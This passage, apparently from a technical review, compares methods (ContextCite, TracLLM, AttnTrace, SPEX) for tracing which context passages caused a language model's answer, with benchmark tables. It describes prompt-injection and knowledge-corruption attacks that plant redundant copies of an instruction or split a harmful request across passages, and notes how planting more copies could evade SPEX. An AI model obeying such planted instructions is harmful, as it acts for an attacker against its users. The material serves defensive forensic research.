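The penalty works well because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. Deleting both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from deleting each alone, so the two sentences barely interacted on that scale.

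In tests on prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. Two of the test sets contained only 20 and 22 examples. Each context had one injected text, so removing parts of the context one at a time should also have found it.

Redundant copies of the injected text would be harder to find. If there are five, only one mask in 32 deletes them all, on average. With 32 masks, there is a 36% chance that the false answer never disappears, leaving very little variation for the regression to fit.

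### Scoring groups and reading attention

TracLLM uses fewer queries by scoring groups of passages first. It finds the five most important of 200 passages as follows.

1. Split the context into eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single feature, for example with a Shapley value.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and split each in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining group is a single passage.

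This takes six rounds. With 20 random orderings per round, TracLLM needs at most about 1,200 queries to compute its Shapley values, compared with 4,000 for 20 random orderings of all 200 passages.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every planted passage if the attack follows a pure OR or AND rule, the Shapley values are exact, and the final list is long enough. Under either rule, a group's Shapley value is positive if it contains a planted passage and zero otherwise, so the search never discards a planted passage. The guarantee does not extend to identifying which rule applies.

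*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, uses the language model's attention weights instead. These internal numbers control how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the processing of later tokens. AttnTrace scores a passage by the average attention weight from the answer to the five tokens in the passage with the highest weights.

Redundant copies lower each other's scores here too, because attention weights add up to 1 and are split among similar tokens. If the model represents five tokens identically, none can get more than 0.2, the same as the Shapley value for five copies. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results. A subset contains two of the five copies on average, so the weight is split among fewer copies.

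AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, so it is not model-agnostic. For closed models, Wang and colleagues ran it on a smaller open model, Llama 3.1-8B. When they planted an instruction three times in contexts for GPT-5, AttnTrace still found 92% of the planted passages this way.

### Results with five planted copies

The two papers use the same main tests. For prompt injection on MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset, the researchers inserted the same instruction at five random places in documents of about 11,000 words, which they split into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption on another dataset, HotpotQA, they planted five false passages per question in a database from which the system retrieved 50. Each method returned five passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned.

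| Method | MuSiQue precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 146 |
| LIME / ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170 |
| Passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8 |

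Recall on MuSiQue could not go much above 0.82 because each method could return only five passages, while a document had about six passages on average that contained inserted text. Some of the inserted instructions ran across the boundary between two passages, which raised the count.

Removing one passage at a time did as badly as the five-passage example predicts, so the interaction very probably caused its errors. The best remedy was to score each passage alone, without considering combinations. This matched TracLLM on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time. It works because each copy of the injected text is enough by itself to produce the output.

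### Why Shapley values missed a third of the copies

On MuSiQue, the Shapley estimates used only five random orderings of the passages. In each ordering, the first of the five planted copies causes the false answer and gets all the credit. Five orderings therefore credit $5(1 - 0.8^5) \approx 3.4$ different copies on average, or 67% of them, which is close to the measured precision of 0.68.

With 20 orderings, the same calculation gives 99%, and Wang and colleagues measured 0.95, about the same as TracLLM. So the gap between Shapley values and TracLLM on this dataset came from sampling too few orderings. Interactions made more orderings necessary, since without them every ordering would give the same scores. But running more orderings solved the problem, even though the explanation still had only one score per passage.

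This doesn't explain the results on HotpotQA, where going from 10 to 20 orderings should have raised precision from 89% to 99% but only raised it from 75% to 78%. Some of the false passages may have been too weak to produce the answer alone, or genuine passages may have supported it.

LIME's errors are also harder to explain. About 16 of its 500 masks would delete all five copies. By the earlier calculation for five required features, with keeping and deleting swapped, that should be enough to rank the five copies at the top. In a small test on ten documents, LIME still did worse than TracLLM even with a large computing budget. In the AttnTrace paper, Wang and colleagues suspect that the answer's probability is noisy and changes with the length of the context. That would affect any method that deletes passages, with or without interactions.

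The TracLLM paper also varies the number of copies, but it compares TracLLM only with a method that scores each passage alone. The results are averages over three datasets for each type of attack.

| Copies planted | Prompt injection, passage alone | Prompt injection, TracLLM | Knowledge corruption, passage alone | Knowledge corruption, TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.93 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.92 |
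| 3 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.96 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.83 |

The entries are precision and recall. With a single copy, precision can't go much above 0.2 because the methods still return five passages, so recall is the better measure. TracLLM's lead in recall is largest with a single copy. There are no other planted passages for that copy to interact with, so the lead must come from something else, perhaps interactions between the planted passage and genuine ones.

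### Attacks that need several passages

Scoring each passage on its own should fail when an attack needs two of them. Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking GPT-4o-mini with pairs of passages that work together, much like the pair about Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages for prompt injection and 91% for knowledge corruption, while scoring each passage on its own found 14% and 36%. This is good evidence that an interaction caused a baseline's errors, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they also switched to a different language model and measured how similar the answers were instead of how probable.

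Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on the same kind of pairs, and it found 98% and 99%. They also split instructions into four parts. Two passages each contained half of a harmful request, and the other two told the model to find the halves, join them and respond to the result. AttnTrace had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.87 on MuSiQue. RAGOrigin, which scores each passage independently, had a precision of 0.33, compared with the 0.99 it had on five copies of a complete instruction.

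Interactions probably explain much of that drop, but the split attack also targeted GPT-4o-mini instead of Llama, and the researchers removed the user's own instruction because current models otherwise tended to resist the attack. Neither paper reports results for LIME, single removal or ordinary Shapley values on split instructions. Single removal might do well, since deleting any part stops the attack.

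TracLLM and AttnTrace both report one score per passage, so a list of scores can be enough to find passages that work together. Neither list shows how they work together, although TracLLM computes that information. It scores each passage on its own, by removing only that passage, and by Shapley value, then doubles the removal score and reports only the highest of the three. A redundant copy scores 1 on its own and 0 by removal, while part of a split instruction scores 0 on its own and 1 by removal. An investigator who saw both scores could tell the two attacks apart.

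TracLLM also changes the Shapley values by averaging only the largest 20% of a passage's marginal contributions, because the smaller ones dilute the scores of important passages. With enough orderings, a planted passage would then score 1 in all three rows of the first table. This makes planted passages easier to find, but it removes even the difference between scores of 0.2 and 0.5.

The researchers then deleted the passages TracLLM had found and asked the question again. When the context contained three copies of an instruction, deleting five passages reduced the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 77% to 3%. Since any remaining copy could have kept the attack going, TracLLM must have found nearly all of them. If an instruction were split into parts, the same drop would only prove that TracLLM had found one part. The attacker might then need to replace only that part to restart the attack.

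### Recovering the combinations

An explanation with terms for combinations of inputs would show which inputs work together, but a thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids trying them all by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each contains few inputs.

SPEX represents the model's output on a mask as a Fourier series. For two passages, it is

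$$f = c_0 + c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2 + c_{12}\, s_1 s_2$$

where $s_i$ is −1 if the mask keeps passage $i$ and 1 if it deletes it. The coefficient $c_{12}$ is a quarter of the second difference, so it is 1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR. With $n$ passages there are $2^n$ coefficients, and SPEX looks for the few large ones.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins and add up within each one. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one large coefficient. To identify it, SPEX queries the model again with certain inputs switched from kept to deleted or the reverse. This changes the coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which inputs the coefficient involves. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy channels, so SPEX can usually decode them even when the small coefficients add noise. It then subtracts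 the coefficients it has found from the bins and searches again. SPEX uses three different ways of assigning coefficients to bins.

With the published settings, $n$ inputs require about $3 \times 256 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$ queries, or 27,000 for 128 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces this to about a tenth by fitting boosted decision trees to the masked outputs and extracting the interactions from the trees.

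The reported fidelity of both methods is up to about 20% higher than that of additive methods. Kang and colleagues measured fidelity as $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks. Their baselines included Banzhaf values, which LIME's coefficients converge to with equal weights and no penalty as the number of masks grows. No additive explanation can have a higher $R^2$ on such masks than one built from exact Banzhaf values, so a gain over well-estimated Banzhaf values must come from interactions. This is more direct evidence against the additive form than anything in the attack studies.

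Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, not on attacks, and the abstract of *ProxySPEX* mentions no attacks either. In one example with 128 sentences, the top three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such human annotations are a flat set, so they can confirm which inputs matter but not how they combine.

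The formula suggests that SPEX would handle an instruction split over two passages better than one repeated in many. The split instruction has only three coefficients besides the constant, each of size 1/4. Five redundant copies have 31, each of size 1/32, and ten have 1,023, each smaller than 0.001. That is far too many for 256 bins to separate, so an attacker could violate the assumption that few combinations matter just by planting more copies.

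Queries to a language model are also slow. Single removal on MuSiQue took about 1.7 seconds per passage, and at that speed SPEX would need roughly half a day for one answer unless it ran many queries in parallel. An investigator with five suspect passages from TracLLM or AttnTrace can run the model on all 32 combinations in about a minute, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. If any one of the passages is enough to bring back the false answer, they are redundant copies. If the false answer returns only when two particular passages are both present, the attacker split the instruction between them.
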